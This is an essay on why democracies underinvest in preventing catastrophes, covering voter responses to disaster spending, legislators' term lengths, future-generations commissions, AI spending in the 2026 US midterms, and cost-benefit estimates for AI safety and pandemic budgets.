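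Healy and Malhotra found that disaster relief won votes, while spending on preparedness had no detectable effect on the vote. When relief in a county rose from $1 to $10 per person, the president's party gained about 0.77 percentage points there, or roughly one extra vote for every $27,000. They estimate that a dollar spent on preparedness prevented more than $7 of damage within a single four-year election cycle and about $15 in the long run. Yet the federal government spent about $3 billion a year on relief between 1985 and 2004 and only $195 million on preparedness. The $15 is an average for projects that went ahead, and they accept that the next project would probably be worth somewhat less.

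Their tests of the usual explanations are less well known, and the results don't fit those explanations very well. Voters didn't reward projects that began and ended within one presidential term, as they should have if they ignored preparedness because a later president would get the credit. If voters were short-sighted, money spent in the year before an election should also have won more votes than money spent over three years, but the results were similar. This second test is weak because the timings differed by only about two years, as Jacobs and Matthews (2012) point out in *Why Do Citizens Discount the Future?*, so it doesn't show how voters feel about benefits that are decades away.

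Voters rewarded relief paid directly to individuals, such as farmers who had lost their crops, but not relief for shared purposes such as clearing debris. This is discouraging for AI safety, even if the danger comes soon, because safety measures pay almost nobody directly.

Election results can't show whether voters reject disaster prevention or don't notice it. For *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024) surveyed 2,932 American adults in 2021. When asked whether the government should prioritise prevention or relief, 69% chose prevention and 20% chose relief. Respondents also judged an imaginary governor seeking re-election, who had either raised taxes and cut other programmes to pay for prevention or relief, or refused to do so. Spending more on prevention won the governor 3.3 times as much support as spending more on relief. Respondents to a second survey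 in 2023, when Covid was less prominent, also put prevention first.

People can easily favour prevention in a survey, so Gilens and colleagues also looked at real votes. They found eleven general-election referendums on disaster preparedness that state legislatures had called since 1990. Voters approved nine of them (82%), compared with 75% of such referendums on all subjects. The difference amounts to about one referendum, and some of the votes came soon after a disaster. This is fair evidence only that prevention is not unusually unpopular.

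The two studies are compatible if voters would reward prevention but seldom hear about it. Everyone in the survey knew what the governor had done, whereas a real governor would have to get a flood-control budget into the news. Gilens and colleagues also cite research showing that state legislators wrongly believe their constituents care more about relief than prevention. A politician with that belief has little reason to advertise prevention, and so never finds out that it might have been popular. An AI safety agency could make its work more visible by publicly reporting the dangerous models it had caught. But the survey respondents were thinking of floods and epidemics, which they had lived through, and they may be less willing to pay higher taxes to prevent something that has never happened.

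### Does a longer term help?

If short horizons are the problem, politicians with longer terms should behave differently. Comparing countries doesn't settle this, because countries with long terms may differ from others in many other ways. Argentina accidentally ran something close to the ideal experiment.

When Argentina returned to democracy in 1983, voters elected all 254 members of the lower house at once. Half the seats normally come up every two years, so a public lottery gave half the members two-year terms and the rest four-year terms to restart that cycle. In 2001, senators drew lots for terms of two, four or six years. J-PAL's *Term Length and the Effort of Politicians in Argentina* summarises the results for the first two years, when members with long and short terms worked side by side. Lower-house members with four-year terms attended 57% of committee meetings, compared with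 51% for those with two-year terms, and got nearly twice as many bills approved. On a combined index of effort, members with longer terms scored 0.21 standard deviations higher in the lower house and 0.46 higher in the Senate.

*Term Length and Political Performance* (Dal Bó and Rossi, 2008) found little evidence that members with short terms worked less because they were busy campaigning. The gap in effort in the lower house did not widen as the election approached, and senators with six-year terms worked harder than those with four-year terms even in the first two years, when neither group was campaigning. Longer terms also made less difference to members with safe seats, who could expect to stay anyway. Bills took an average of 327 days from introduction to approval, and only a quarter of the members won re-election. Someone with a two-year term therefore had less reason to start work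 that might not produce results until after they had left.

Titiunik found something similar in the state senates of Arkansas, Illinois and Texas, where senators draw lots for two-year or four-year terms after district boundaries change. Those with two-year terms abstained more often, introduced fewer bills, and raised and spent more campaign money. They did not seem more responsive to their constituents, though the results varied between the states. The main argument for short terms is that they make politicians more responsive.

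Because legislators got their term lengths by chance, these studies are better evidence of cause and effect than the county data on disasters. But they measure how hard legislators work, and that work may go toward short-term benefits, such as a subsidy for next year. They also compare two-year terms with terms of four or six years. They give some reason to think that longer House terms would help a law whose benefits arrived in three or four years, but provide very little evidence about benefits that arrive in fifty.

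### Doubts about delivery

Voters may resist long-term policies for a reason unrelated to how much they value the future. In 2008 Jacobs and Matthews showed a national sample of Americans a plan that would rescue Social Security, the public pension system, but cost people money immediately. Some respondents read that the benefits would arrive after five years, and others after forty.

Support fell when the benefits were further away, mainly because respondents were uncertain whether the plan would work and whether later politicians would keep their promises. Jacobs and Matthews found little sign that impatience was the cause. In an earlier paper on the experiment, *Does Timing Matter?* (2008), they report that people who trusted the government to use money wisely did not detectably discount the delayed benefits, while those with little trust discounted them heavily.

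A voter who says "they'll have spent it on something else by then" doubts that the government will use the money as promised. The case against pure time preference would not answer her objection, because she hasn't said that people in 2050 matter less. She might be persuaded by a fund that ministers can't raid, or by an inspectorate with a good record. Later experiments have not always found that trust makes a difference, so it would be unwise to rely on this one alone. *Policy Attitudes in Institutional Context* (Jacobs and Matthews, 2017) develops the idea into a broader theory that people's support for public investment depends partly on the institutions that would carry it out.

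Governments do sometimes invest for the long term, and Jacobs (2016), in *Policy making for the long term in advanced democracies*, stresses how much democracies differ in their willingness to do so. Jacobs (2011), in *Governing for the long term*, identifies three conditions for such a policy: politicians must be able to survive the electoral risk, have a reasonable idea of what the policy will do, and have the institutional capacity to carry it through.

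Canada overcame all three in the 1990s. Its federal and provincial governments agreed to raise contributions to the public pension plan from under 6% of covered earnings to 9.9% by 2003, long before the plan was due to run short of money. They put the surplus in a fund managed at arm's length from ministers, an arrangement that might reassure distrustful voters. Actuaries could forecast the shortfall fairly well, since most future pensioners were already alive. The governing Liberals won re-election in 2000, while the increases were still being phased in.

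Nobody can forecast an AI catastrophe as reliably as an actuary forecasts retirements. AI safety policy also can't rely on delaying costs, which governments often do to reduce electoral risk. Jacobs and Matthews cite the political scientist Paul Pierson's account of how Margaret Thatcher and Ronald Reagan cut future pensions but delayed the deepest cuts for more than a decade. A government can't delay the cost of a safety test in the same way, because the test has to happen before the developer releases the model.

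### Institutions for people not yet born

Because future people cannot vote, several governments have appointed someone to speak for them. The results so far have depended a good deal on what that person can make politicians do.

Wales has gone furthest in protecting future generations by law. Its Well-being of Future Generations Act of 2015 requires public bodies, including ministers, councils and health boards, to set long-term objectives and take reasonable steps to meet them. A commissioner, who serves for seven years, longer than any term of the Welsh parliament, can review what a public body is doing and recommend changes but cannot veto its decisions. The body must publish its response, and it must follow the recommendation unless it has a good reason not to or finds another way to meet the objective.

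The usual example of the Act's influence is the cancellation in 2019 of a £1.4 billion relief motorway around Newport. Sophie Howe, the first commissioner, had opposed the road, but the first minister, Mark Drakeford, cited its cost and the damage to the environment when he cancelled it, so it is hard to know how much difference she made. The Act has had little force in court, where a judge in a case about a school closure treated its main duty as a broad aspiration that individuals could not enforce.

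Israel gave its commissioner more power over legislators. The Knesset, Israel's parliament, created a Commission for Future Generations in 2001 under a retired judge, Shlomo Shoham. He could demand information from ministries, comment on bills, and ask for time to prepare his comments, which in practice let him slow a bill down. Legislators complained about the expense and the interference. They appointed no successor when his term ended in 2006, and later abolished the post.

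Finland's parliament has had a Committee for the Future since 1993. Once each parliamentary term, the government submits a report on the country's long-term future and the committee drafts the reply. The committee rarely handles bills, so it threatens nobody, which may be why it has survived. It has paid attention to AI for years, commissioning studies of new technologies and questioning a language model, GPT-3, at a hearing in 2021. This helps with prediction, because legislators who have studied a technology are less likely to be surprised by it. But the committee's 17 members are sitting members of parliament who face the same voters as their colleagues.

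Three cases are too few to prove a rule, but the pattern makes sense. Politicians have a reason to abolish an office for future people if it can delay their bills, but an office that only advises does little to obstruct them. The legislature that created the office can usually abolish it by an ordinary vote, and future people can't object.

International efforts are weaker still. The UN declaration of 2024 created no office that can hold a government to its promises, though the General Assembly plans to review progress at its session beginning in 2028. The UN's work on AI comes from a separate agreement adopted on the same day, the Global Digital Compact, which led to a scientific panel on AI and a regular meeting of governments. In the European Commission, Ursula von der Leyen made Glenn Micallef, who took office in December 2024, responsible for intergenerational fairness and asked him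 to prepare a strategy. The Commission's AI Office, which answers to a different commissioner, is responsible for enforcing the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models.

None of these five institutions can make a company test a model. The Welsh Act comes closest, but it imposes duties only on public bodies. A health board might have to consider the long-term effects of an AI system it buys, while the company that trained the system has no duties under the Act.

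### AI in the 2026 midterms

Earlier studies of prevention and elections offered little evidence about AI, because voters had barely thought about it until the American midterm elections of November 2026.

*The AI factions* (Gage, 2026) reports that super PACs focused on AI spent $72.3 million on the elections. Super PACs may spend unlimited sums to influence a race but may not give money to candidates. The best-funded group on the industry's side was Leading the Future. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and Anna Brockman together gave another $25 million. The group wants a single federal law to override the states' AI laws. *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) says such groups aim to block state rules and punish the lawmakers who push for them.

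The clearest case was Alex Bores, who had sponsored New York's RAISE Act in the state assembly and was running for Congress. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, analysed spending by Leading the Future and Public First, a rival network that favours regulation. Bot Mutiny's summary of the analysis, *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), reports that the two networks spent $50.7 million in the primaries, including $21.3 million for or against Bores. He lost in June. Since both sides spent heavily, his defeat doesn't show that the industry's money beat him. But any state legislator thinking of sponsoring a safety bill could see that it might draw heavy spending against them at the next election.

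The theory of concentrated costs predicts that companies facing regulation will outspend a public whose members each gain only a little. But by Gage's count, the industry's side spent $27.9 million, while groups that want safety rules or oppose the industry on other grounds spent $44.4 million. Evidently, a few committed donors can pay to represent a very large, scattered interest. The comparison may overstate the safety side's lead, though. It leaves out lobbying, and Bot Mutiny notes that Leading the Future routed more than $30 million through new Delaware companies, which a watchdog says broke disclosure rules.

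The industry's side did badly in the general election. Stan's *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (2026) reports that its largest bet, in South Carolina, failed and that most of the Republicans whom AI super PACs supported lost. In *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*, White (2026) found that the side backed by crypto and AI money had lost nine of the twelve competitive races called by November 4. These results are easy to overstate, because White's figures combine the two industries, and Democrats won control of Congress, so many Republicans would have lost whoever supported them. Records of wins and losses also depend on which races a group enters. Gage reports that all eleven candidates targeted by two groups hostile to the AI industry lost, but White's *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (2026) notes that super PACs on the other side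 also had a perfect record in the races they were always going to win.

There is better evidence that voters cared about AI in some form. In an NBC exit poll cited by Gage, 56% called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. Voters went against the industry in 40 of 41 local ballot measures on data centres. In *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, Chow (2026) also emphasises anger about data centres. People can see a data centre from the road and blame it for their electricity bills, so it is the kind of present, local cost that voters should notice, according to the theory. The exit poll did not separate data centres from AI, and it doesn't show how many of the 56% were thinking about human extinction.

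Concern about extinction rose after Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September and the Senate's response to it. Members of Congress have mostly proposed measures that are easy to picture, such as Lieu and Moran's kill switch and Sanders and Casar's ban on superintelligence. A politician can describe either in a sentence and claim credit on the day it passes. It is harder to campaign on five more years of funding for a team of evaluators, even if the evaluators would do more good. The electoral horizon may therefore affect both the kind and amount of AI safety policy governments adopt.

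### If catastrophe could come within a term or two

The Congress elected in November sits until January 2029, and some forecasts for very capable AI fall within its term. A politician who expects danger from AI that soon has a reason to act even if she doesn't care about distant generations or what happens after she leaves office. How much this changes her incentives depends on how likely the danger is, as well as when it is expected.

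Toby Ord's estimate of a 10% risk over a century, spread evenly, comes to about 0.4% per four-year presidential term. A president who ignored that risk would have a better than 99% chance of leaving office before anything happened. Paul Christiano's estimate is far higher, closer to 10% than to 1% for the next year alone. At 10% a year, the risk over four years would be 34%, too high for a sensible president to count on escaping it.

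Even then, the threat of losing an election adds little. If the disaster would kill everyone, the president's wish to stay alive is a much stronger motive to prevent it than the wish for a second term. If most voters would survive, they may judge the president mainly on the response. In Healy and Malhotra's data, disaster damage did not detectably reduce the vote share of the president's party, while relief payments increased it. FEMA officials told Healy and Malhotra that the agency's focus on relief had grown partly because, after an earthquake and a hurricane, people criticized slow help for victims rather than poor preparation.

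A near danger removes some of the obstacle. A politician who supports prevention may still be in office when it works, and voters who doubt that governments keep forty-year promises have less reason to doubt a two-year one. The smaller AI incidents of the summer also made the danger more visible. But the industry's costs still come before the benefits, and they may be larger if a short deadline forces developers to delay models that are nearly ready. And if a takeover that might have happened in 2028 doesn't happen, voters that November still won't know whether the safety law prevented it or the danger was never real.

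The millennium bug was a problem of this kind. Many computers stored years as two digits, and engineers feared that the machines would fail when 1999 became 2000. Governments and companies spent hundreds of billions of dollars on repairs, very little went wrong, and people have argued ever since about whether the repairs prevented a disaster or the experts had exaggerated the risk. So governments can act in time even when they have little hope of credit. But acting was easier then because everyone knew the date, and a company that repaired its computers was mostly protecting itself. An AI developer that delays a model to test it bears the whole cost of the delay, and most of the people it protects are not its customers.

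## The argument that present lives alone justify more spending

Shulman and Thornley argue that the United States should fund a package of measures against catastrophe, costing up to $400 billion over ten years, and that the benefits to Americans alive today would justify the cost. Their argument does not rely on longtermism, although their chapter appeared in *Essays on Longtermism* (2025). If they are right, an official could defend the budget with the methods that agencies already use for road safety.

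### Two forerunners

The judge Richard Posner made a similar case in his 2004 book *Catastrophe*. He divided what a government spends each year on a danger by the loss the disaster would cause. The result is the yearly probability at which spending equals the expected loss. Posner concluded that if the real probability is much higher, the government is spending too little. In a talk covered by the magazine Reason, he valued the loss from a terrorist plague that killed 100 million Americans at $1 quadrillion, counting $7 million for each death and $300 trillion for pain and suffering. The federal government was spending $2 billion a year on research against such an attack. By Posner's method, that would be about right if the yearly chance of an attack was 1 in 500,000.

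In *The Big One*, a review of Posner's book, Parson (2007) found the conclusions more persuasive than the method. Posner compared total spending with the total loss, but a government needs to know how far extra spending would reduce the danger. If no available measure would reduce it, the right budget is zero, however terrible the disaster. Parson also objected that Posner cut the value of a life to $50,000 whenever the chance of death was below one in a million. Posner put the loss from human extinction at $600 trillion by doubling six billion deaths to allow for future lives and valuing each at $50,000. At the $2 million he used for more likely disasters, the six billion deaths alone would have come to $12,000 trillion.

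Matheny's *Reducing the Risk of Human Extinction* (2007) relied mainly on the value of future lives. The Lifeboat Foundation reports his estimate that asteroid defence could save a year of life for about $2.50. But RealClearScience's *How Much Should We Spend to Avert Our Own Extinction?* (2020) also quotes him as arguing that even if humanity were going to die out within a generation, ordinary values for a statistical life would justify spending $16 billion to $32 billion a year on asteroid defence. By Posner's figures, actual spending was about $4 million.

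Matheny's range is plausible as an upper limit. Parson puts the expected toll from asteroids at 1,000 to 10,000 deaths a year worldwide. At $3 million per life, preventing all of them would be worth $3 billion to $30 billion a year, but a new telescope would remove only part of the risk.

### The calculation

Shulman and Thornley first list measures so that they can compare their cost with their effect. Most of the money would go towards dealing with pandemics. It would pay for protective equipment, prototype vaccines, safer laboratories and a Nucleic Acid Observatory, a network that would check waterways and wastewater for new pathogens. To make nuclear war less likely, the government could take missiles off hair-trigger alert and strengthen international inspections. For AI, the government would fund research on making powerful systems do what people intend, on understanding how neural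 networks work, and on governance.

The items add up to $319.6 billion over ten years, which Shulman and Thornley round up to $400 billion. They expect the package to cut the chance of a global catastrophe, an event that kills at least 5 billion people, by at least 0.1 percentage points over the decade. They then value that cut as follows:

1. The world will have fewer than 9 billion people until 2035. If everyone faces the same risk, a global catastrophe gives each person at least a 5/9 chance of dying.
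2. A 0.1-point cut in the chance of catastrophe therefore lowers each American's risk of death by about 0.055 points. Across 330 million Americans, that prevents about 181,500 expected deaths.
3. At $7 million each, the lowest value of a statistical life (VSL) in the Department of Transportation's range for 2021, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
4. Suppose the government pays the whole cost at the start and the benefit arrives only after ten years. At a discount rate of 7%, the $1.27 trillion is worth $646 billion today.

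The package's $646 billion in benefits exceeds its $400 billion cost, so it passes the cost-benefit test. It costs each American about $1,200 and lowers their risk of dying over the decade by about 1 in 1,800, a reduction worth nearly $2,000 today at these values.

Some of the Americans who would die in a catastrophe in 2035 had not been born when Shulman and Thornley wrote. They calculate that people already alive in 2025 would receive about 80% of the years of life saved. That share is worth $517 billion, so the package passes the cost-benefit test even without counting anyone born later.

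They consider these assumptions very cautious and think a cut of 0.5 percentage points is a better estimate. With that cut, the department's main VSL of $11.8 million and a discount rate of 3%, the benefit is about $8 trillion, more than 20 times the cost. The larger cut in risk multiplies the benefit by five, and the higher VSL and lower discount rate together multiply it by about two and a half.

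The pandemic measures have a separate justification. By one estimate, Covid cost the United States $16 trillion, and pandemics that bad have come about once a century. Lowering the yearly chance of another from 1% to 0.8% would be worth $32 billion a year, slightly more than the pandemic measures cost. This is the most secure part of the case because the frequency comes from history, while there is no such record to support the AI measures.

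### What the AI money has to achieve

Pandemic measures take about $300 billion of the $319.6 billion. AI safety and governance get at most $10 billion, or 3%, although AI accounts for more than half of the risk on the estimates Shulman and Thornley use. The package could therefore cut the overall risk by 0.1 percentage points almost entirely by preventing pandemics, which would be little evidence that the AI spending was worthwhile.

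The AI programme can be assessed separately from the rest with a break-even calculation. If cutting the ten-year chance of a global catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points is worth $646 billion, the programme is worth its $10 billion cost if it cuts that chance by 0.1 × 10/646, or about 0.0015 percentage points (about 1 in 65,000). Counting only benefits to Americans alive in 2025, the required cut is about 1 in 52,000.

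How hard that is depends on how dangerous AI is:

| Estimate of AI risk | Risk over the period | Share the programme must remove |
|---|---|---|
| Ord: 10% over a century | 1% in ten years | 0.15% |
| Superforecasters: 0.38% | 0.04% in ten years | 4% |
| LeCun: below 0.01% | below 0.001% in ten years | more than all of it |
| Christiano: closer to 10% than 1% | above 5% in one year | less than 0.03% |

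The second and third rows treat each estimate as the risk over a century, spread evenly across the years. The programme would be worth the money on Toby Ord's estimate even if it were almost entirely ineffective, but not on Yann LeCun's, even if it worked perfectly. An official unsure which estimate is right could give Ord's a small weight and still find the programme worth funding, as long as there is some reason to expect the research to work.

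### How good the risk estimates are

Shulman and Thornley combine Ord's estimates of risk over a century: 10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for nuclear war. Together these give at least a 17% chance of a global catastrophe, or about 1.85% per decade. An American then has about a 1% chance of dying in one over the next ten years, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car crash.

Ord published most of these figures in 2020, and officials still cite his work. The Australian minister Andrew Leigh quoted Ord's overall estimate of 1 in 6 for the coming century in a May 2026 lecture, *The economics of human extinction* (Australian Treasury, 2026). Leigh described this as the chance of extinction, but Ord was estimating the chance of existential catastrophe, which includes permanent losses that leave people alive.

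That distinction also complicates Shulman and Thornley's estimates. They use Ord's 10% for existential catastrophe from AI as if every such event would kill at least 5 billion people. If half of AI takeovers left most people alive, the relevant figure would be 5%. They also count every full-scale nuclear war as a global catastrophe, although Shulman thinks severe famine after such a war is less likely than some researchers do. On the other hand, Ord's figures for AI and pandemics leave out disasters that would kill billions but that humanity would recover from.

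Estimates from 2026, including those in Growiec and Prettner's list, mostly widen the range. Paul Christiano's estimate of takeover risk in the next year alone is higher than Shulman and Thornley's estimate for all three dangers over a decade. Spreading Ord's estimate evenly over a century also looks hard to defend now that many forecasters expect very capable AI soon.

The four-step calculation uses only the size of the cut in risk, not the estimate of the risk itself. The estimate is still needed to judge whether a cut of that size is believable. A cut of 0.1 percentage points removes about 5% of a 1.85% risk, and a cut of 0.5 points removes about 27%. If the real risk were a tenth as large, the package would have to remove more than half of it to achieve even the cautious 0.1-point cut.

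### The missing evidence on effectiveness

The 0.1-percentage-point effect is the weakest premise, because Shulman and Thornley give almost no evidence for it. They say they lack the room for a full defence and ask readers to imagine a huge number of worlds that match everything known about this one. They claim that the package would prevent a global catastrophe this decade in at least one in 1,000 of those worlds. Although this thought experiment makes the claim easier to picture, it doesn't help readers check it.

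For AI, the estimate would have to be based on what the research would discover and whether developers would use it. If $10 billion reduced the risk at the rate that Greaves and colleagues assumed for their £1 billion of grants, it would reduce the risk by about 1 in 13,000, five times what the programme needs. But their rate was also a guess, so this comparison is weak evidence that the programme would reduce the risk enough.

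Ord, commenting on a draft of the chapter, warned that government analysts usually disapprove of large spending decisions that depend on speculative estimates. Thornley agreed that this was a major problem, but replied that an unbiased guess is as likely to be too low as too high. That is a fair point, but a budget office mostly sees estimates from people who want the money, and it has no good way to tell whether they are unbiased.

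Ord also pointed out that an average can hide bad spending. Suppose half of the $400 billion produced benefits of $500 billion and the other half produced only $146 billion, less than the $200 billion it cost. The package as a whole would pass, but the government should fund only the first half. Because the cautious version passes by a modest margin, Ord expected a proper analysis to support a smaller package. Thornley replied that each measure would plausibly pass on more reasonable assumptions, and added a paragraph to the chapter giving a less cautious estimate. The reply would be stronger if the chapter estimated each measure's effect separately, because readers could then tell which parts of the package Ord's objection would remove.

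### Who would die, and who would pay

The assumption that everyone faces the same risk makes little difference for AI. If an AI catastrophe killed everyone, an American's chance of dying would be 100% instead of 5/9, and the $10 billion programme would break even at about 1 in 116,000. If Americans were only half as likely to die as the average person, the break-even point would be about 1 in 32,000.

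The assumption that Americans face the same risk as people elsewhere matters more for the whole package. A rich country that exports food might lose a smaller share of its people to a famine after a nuclear war, and might get vaccines first in a pandemic. Halving the American risk cuts the benefit from $646 billion to $323 billion, which is less than the $400 billion budget. But a nuclear war between the United States and Russia could easily kill a larger share of Americans than of people elsewhere.

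Smaller countries would find it harder to justify the same package. Ord noted that Britain has about a fifth of America's population and values a statistical life at about a fifth of the main American figure, so its benefits would be about 25 times smaller. Even in the less cautious version, the benefit-cost ratio would fall from 20 to about 0.8. Britain could still justify the AI part, because on those less cautious values a $10 billion programme would be worthwhile for British people alone if it cut the risk by about 1 in 6,400.

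Thornley answered that countries could share the cost. His chapter with Shulman gives the example of a $1 trillion measure that cuts the risk by 0.1 percentage points. On their cautious figures, it would cost the United States more than it was worth, but a group of countries could gain from splitting the bill. Ord replied that international agreements are notoriously hard to reach, even when every party would benefit. Leigh explains in the Australian Treasury lecture that every country benefits when one of them makes the world safer, so each government has a reason to hope that others will pay. Thornley took some encouragement from the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty to protect the ozone layer. American officials had calculated that the United States would gain by acting alone and would gain more if others joined. The AI programme is in a similar position if it achieves its 1 in 65,000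 reduction in risk, because the United States could then fund it without waiting for a treaty.

### When there is more than one catastrophe

Shulman and Thornley compare the package with a world in which the government does nothing else. Martin and Pindyck (2015), in *Averting Catastrophes*, show that this comparison can give the wrong answer when the projects are large. If a society faces five possible catastrophes and preventing each one passes a cost-benefit test on its own, it may do best to prevent only three, and not necessarily the three with the highest benefit-cost ratios.

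Their simplest example has two catastrophes. Each is certain to halve what people can consume at some later date, so together they would leave a quarter. The curvature of utility (μ) is 2, and there is no discounting. People would give up to 40% of their consumption, now and later, to prevent one of the catastrophes. Preventing either one costs 35%, so each project passes on its own.

But people would give up only 60% to prevent both, not 80%. After paying 35% for the first project they are poorer, so each further sacrifice hurts more. Total welfare is highest, at −4.62, if they prevent just one catastrophe, compared with −4.73 if they prevent both and −5 if they prevent neither. So they should prevent only one, even though both projects passed the test.

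The example also gives a reason to spend more. People would give up 33% to prevent one of the two catastrophes if it were the only one possible, but 40% if the other threatened them too. The other catastrophe would leave them poorer, which makes it more valuable to protect what they would have left. An analyst who studied AI risk while ignoring pandemics and nuclear war could therefore undervalue preventing an AI catastrophe.

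The problem largely disappears when projects are small compared with the economy and not too numerous. Shulman and Thornley's package would cost about $40 billion a year, roughly 0.15% of American GDP, and the AI part would cost about $1 billion. Paying for one would hardly affect what Americans could spend on the other. The ordinary test is therefore a reasonable approximation here, though it would not be for a policy that took several per cent of national income every year.

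Martin and Pindyck (2019), in *Welfare Costs of Catastrophes*, extend the first model, which deals with lost consumption, to events that kill people. They find that society would give up more than 10% of its consumption to eliminate major pandemics. They also warn that the VSL suits only small changes in risk. Shulman and Thornley mostly respect that limit, since they apply the VSL to a change of 0.055 percentage points per person.

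### Why the future-generations argument overshoots

Shulman and Thornley's second reason for relying on present lives is that the future-generations argument goes too far, because it would justify almost any sacrifice for a slightly lower existential risk. They think it could lead a government to set up isolated colonies, cut Social Security, raise consumption taxes, pay other countries large fees to let Americans monitor their water supplies, or regulate technology so cautiously that living people miss out on cures.

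Willingness to pay limits how much spending can be justified. If the package is worth $2,000 to an American, a version that costs $5,000 and achieves no more fails the cost-benefit test. The future-generations argument, at least when it multiplies the number of possible people by the value of their lives, sets no comparable limit until the cost is enormous.

Ord disagreed that longtermists must support excessive spending. Many people believe that everyone matters equally wherever they were born, but don't think their government should impoverish them to help foreigners. Longtermists can similarly believe that people matter equally whenever they live, and still accept limits on what a government may take from its citizens. Ord added that some people think extinction is especially bad because it would break a chain of some 10,000 generations, which is a reason that doesn't depend on adding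 up future lives. His own proposals are fairly modest. He has recommended raising world spending on existential risk at least a hundredfold, from less than a thousandth of 1% of world output, and suggested 1% as a possible long-term target.

Thornley accepted that other longtermist arguments might not overshoot, but replied that they don't establish how large a cut in risk a government should demand for each $1 billion it spends. His seems to be the better point. Ord shows that a longtermist can consistently stop at a moderate budget, but the limit then comes from separate beliefs about fairness or political feasibility. A budget office would still need a way to turn those beliefs into a number.

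They also disagreed about whether going further would be undemocratic. Ord thought elected leaders may act on moral reasons before the public fully shares them, as leaders did in ending slavery. Thornley accepted arguing on behalf of future people but objected to governments imposing heavy burdens that go well beyond what citizens are willing to pay. He agreed that a small, inefficient programme would not be undemocratic in this sense.

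### Refuges and the remaining gap

A government that counted only present lives would spend little on refuges for survivors, so Shulman and Thornley would base funding for them on citizens' altruistic willingness to pay. If Americans were willing to contribute an average of $5 a year each, the government could spend $1.65 billion a year, which they think is enough for extensive refuges. They are hopeful that longtermists can win people over, since environmentalism grew from a fringe movement into a major cause in about sixty years.

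The $5 is an illustration, and no survey in the chapter shows that Americans would pay it. A sealed refuge could protect people from a virus or a failed harvest, but a hostile AI system capable of killing everyone outside might well find a way in.

Shulman and Thornley claim that their policy, with refuges included, would reduce existential risk by almost as much as a strong longtermist policy would. One reason is that the two policies would start with many of the same measures, including AI safety research. The other is that each additional measure reduces risk by less when others are already in place. In their example, there is a 10% chance that an engineered pathogen infects more than 1,000 people, and a 10% chance that it then causes an existential catastrophe, so the total risk is 1%. A reform that makes research safer halves the first chance and cuts the total by 0.5 percentage points.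 If an early-warning network has already halved the second chance, the same reform cuts the total by only 0.25 points.

This supports diminishing returns, but the numbers are invented, and a difference small enough to fit "almost as much" can still be large to a longtermist. If 100 trillion people are at stake, a gap of 0.01 percentage points between the two policies is worth 10 billion expected lives. Ord also thought the gap would be wider than Shulman and Thornley suggest, because he expected the ordinary cost-benefit test to support a smaller package than theirs. Their claim is more convincing for the first few billion dollars of spending. They estimated that spending to reduce catastrophic risk from AI was below $100 million a year when they wrote, so both policies would begin by paying for much of the same neglected work.

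Ord still worried about persuasion. Civil servants who must apply a cost-benefit test may find the argument useful, but he thought it would bore or repel many voters and politicians, some of whom respond better to appeals about future generations. Thornley replied that the test is for deciding which measures a government funds, and that advocates can also give other reasons for them. A senator could therefore ask for the $10 billion for the sake of people's great-grandchildren, as long as the programme would also be worth the money to people alive today.

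## Jones's estimate of how much national income to spend

Shulman and Thornley assess whether a particular package is worth its cost, while Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, estimates how large the best budget would be. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) concludes that under most of the assumptions he tries, spending at least 1% of GDP a year could be justified even if people cared nothing about future generations. Gilson (2026), who interviewed Jones, puts that at more than $310 billion a year for the United States. The AI part of Shulman and Thornley's package would cost about $1 billion a year.

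### From Covid to $100,000 a person

Jones starts with the Covid pandemic, which killed about 0.3% of people. The United States lost nearly 4% of GDP as people cut back on economic activity to avoid infection. Many experts think the risk from AI over the next decade or two is at least as large, so Jones suggests that a similar sacrifice could be worthwhile.

Jones uses the comparison only briefly, noting that the pandemic was short and that nobody has shown 4% was the right amount to give up. Covid also mostly killed old people, who had fewer years to lose. The 0.3% died despite the lost output, so the two figures don't show how many deaths the sacrifice prevented. If people would give up 4% of one year's GDP to avoid a 0.3% risk, they would proportionally give up about 13% to avoid a 1% risk, or 1.3% a year over ten years.

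Using the value of a statistical life (VSL) gives a larger number. At $10 million a life, a person would pay $100,000 to avoid a 1% risk of death. That is more than a year of American GDP per person (about $85,000), but it protects all of the person's remaining years, perhaps 40 or more. If the danger is spread over the next two decades, $100,000 comes to $5,000 a year, or roughly 6% of income. This is the most people would pay to remove the whole risk, so a programme that removed a tenth of it would be worth a tenth as much.

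### The condition for the best budget

Jones therefore needs a model that includes how well the money works. In it, a typical person divides income between consumption, c, and spending on safety, x. The chance of extinction, δ(x), falls as x rises. At the best budget, the last dollar of safety spending does exactly as much good as the last dollar of consumption:

u′(c) = −δ′(x) × βV

The left side is the well-being lost by consuming a dollar less. On the right, −δ′(x) is how much that dollar lowers the risk, V is the value of the life that follows if people survive, and β discounts it to the present. Multiplying both sides by x and dividing by u′(c) × c gives a more useful version:

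s ÷ (1 − s) = effectiveness × risk × value of life

Here s is the share of income spent on safety, and 1 − s is the share left for consumption. Effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when safety spending rises by 1%. The value of life is measured in years of consumption. Americans consumed about $56,000 each in 2023, so a value of $10 million is about 180 years of consumption.

For a rough estimate, Jones assumes that the risk is 1% and that 1% more spending would cut it by at least 0.01% of its size. People should then spend about 1.8% of GDP (0.01 × 1% × 180).

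### From 1.8% to 15.8%

The full model gives much larger numbers. Jones's March 2025 draft assumes a 1% chance of extinction at the end of ten years, half of which no amount of money can remove. Spending a whole year's GDP would eliminate half of the rest, bringing the total risk down to 0.75%, and a second year's GDP would bring it to 0.625%. These are the best budgets in the draft, changing one assumption at a time:

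| Case | Share of GDP each year | Risk that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8% | 0.67% |
| Initial risk of 0.5% | 8.3% | 0.39% |
| Initial risk of 2% | 23.2% | 1.20% |
| Money can remove at most 20% of the risk | 5.9% | 0.93% |
| A year's GDP eliminates only 20% of the removable risk | 7.2% | 0.93% |
| Life worth $5 million | 8.3% | 0.78% |
| Danger 5 years away | 16.9% | 0.78% |
| Danger 20 years away | 10.2% | 0.62% |
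| Some concern for one future generation | 29.5% | 0.56% |

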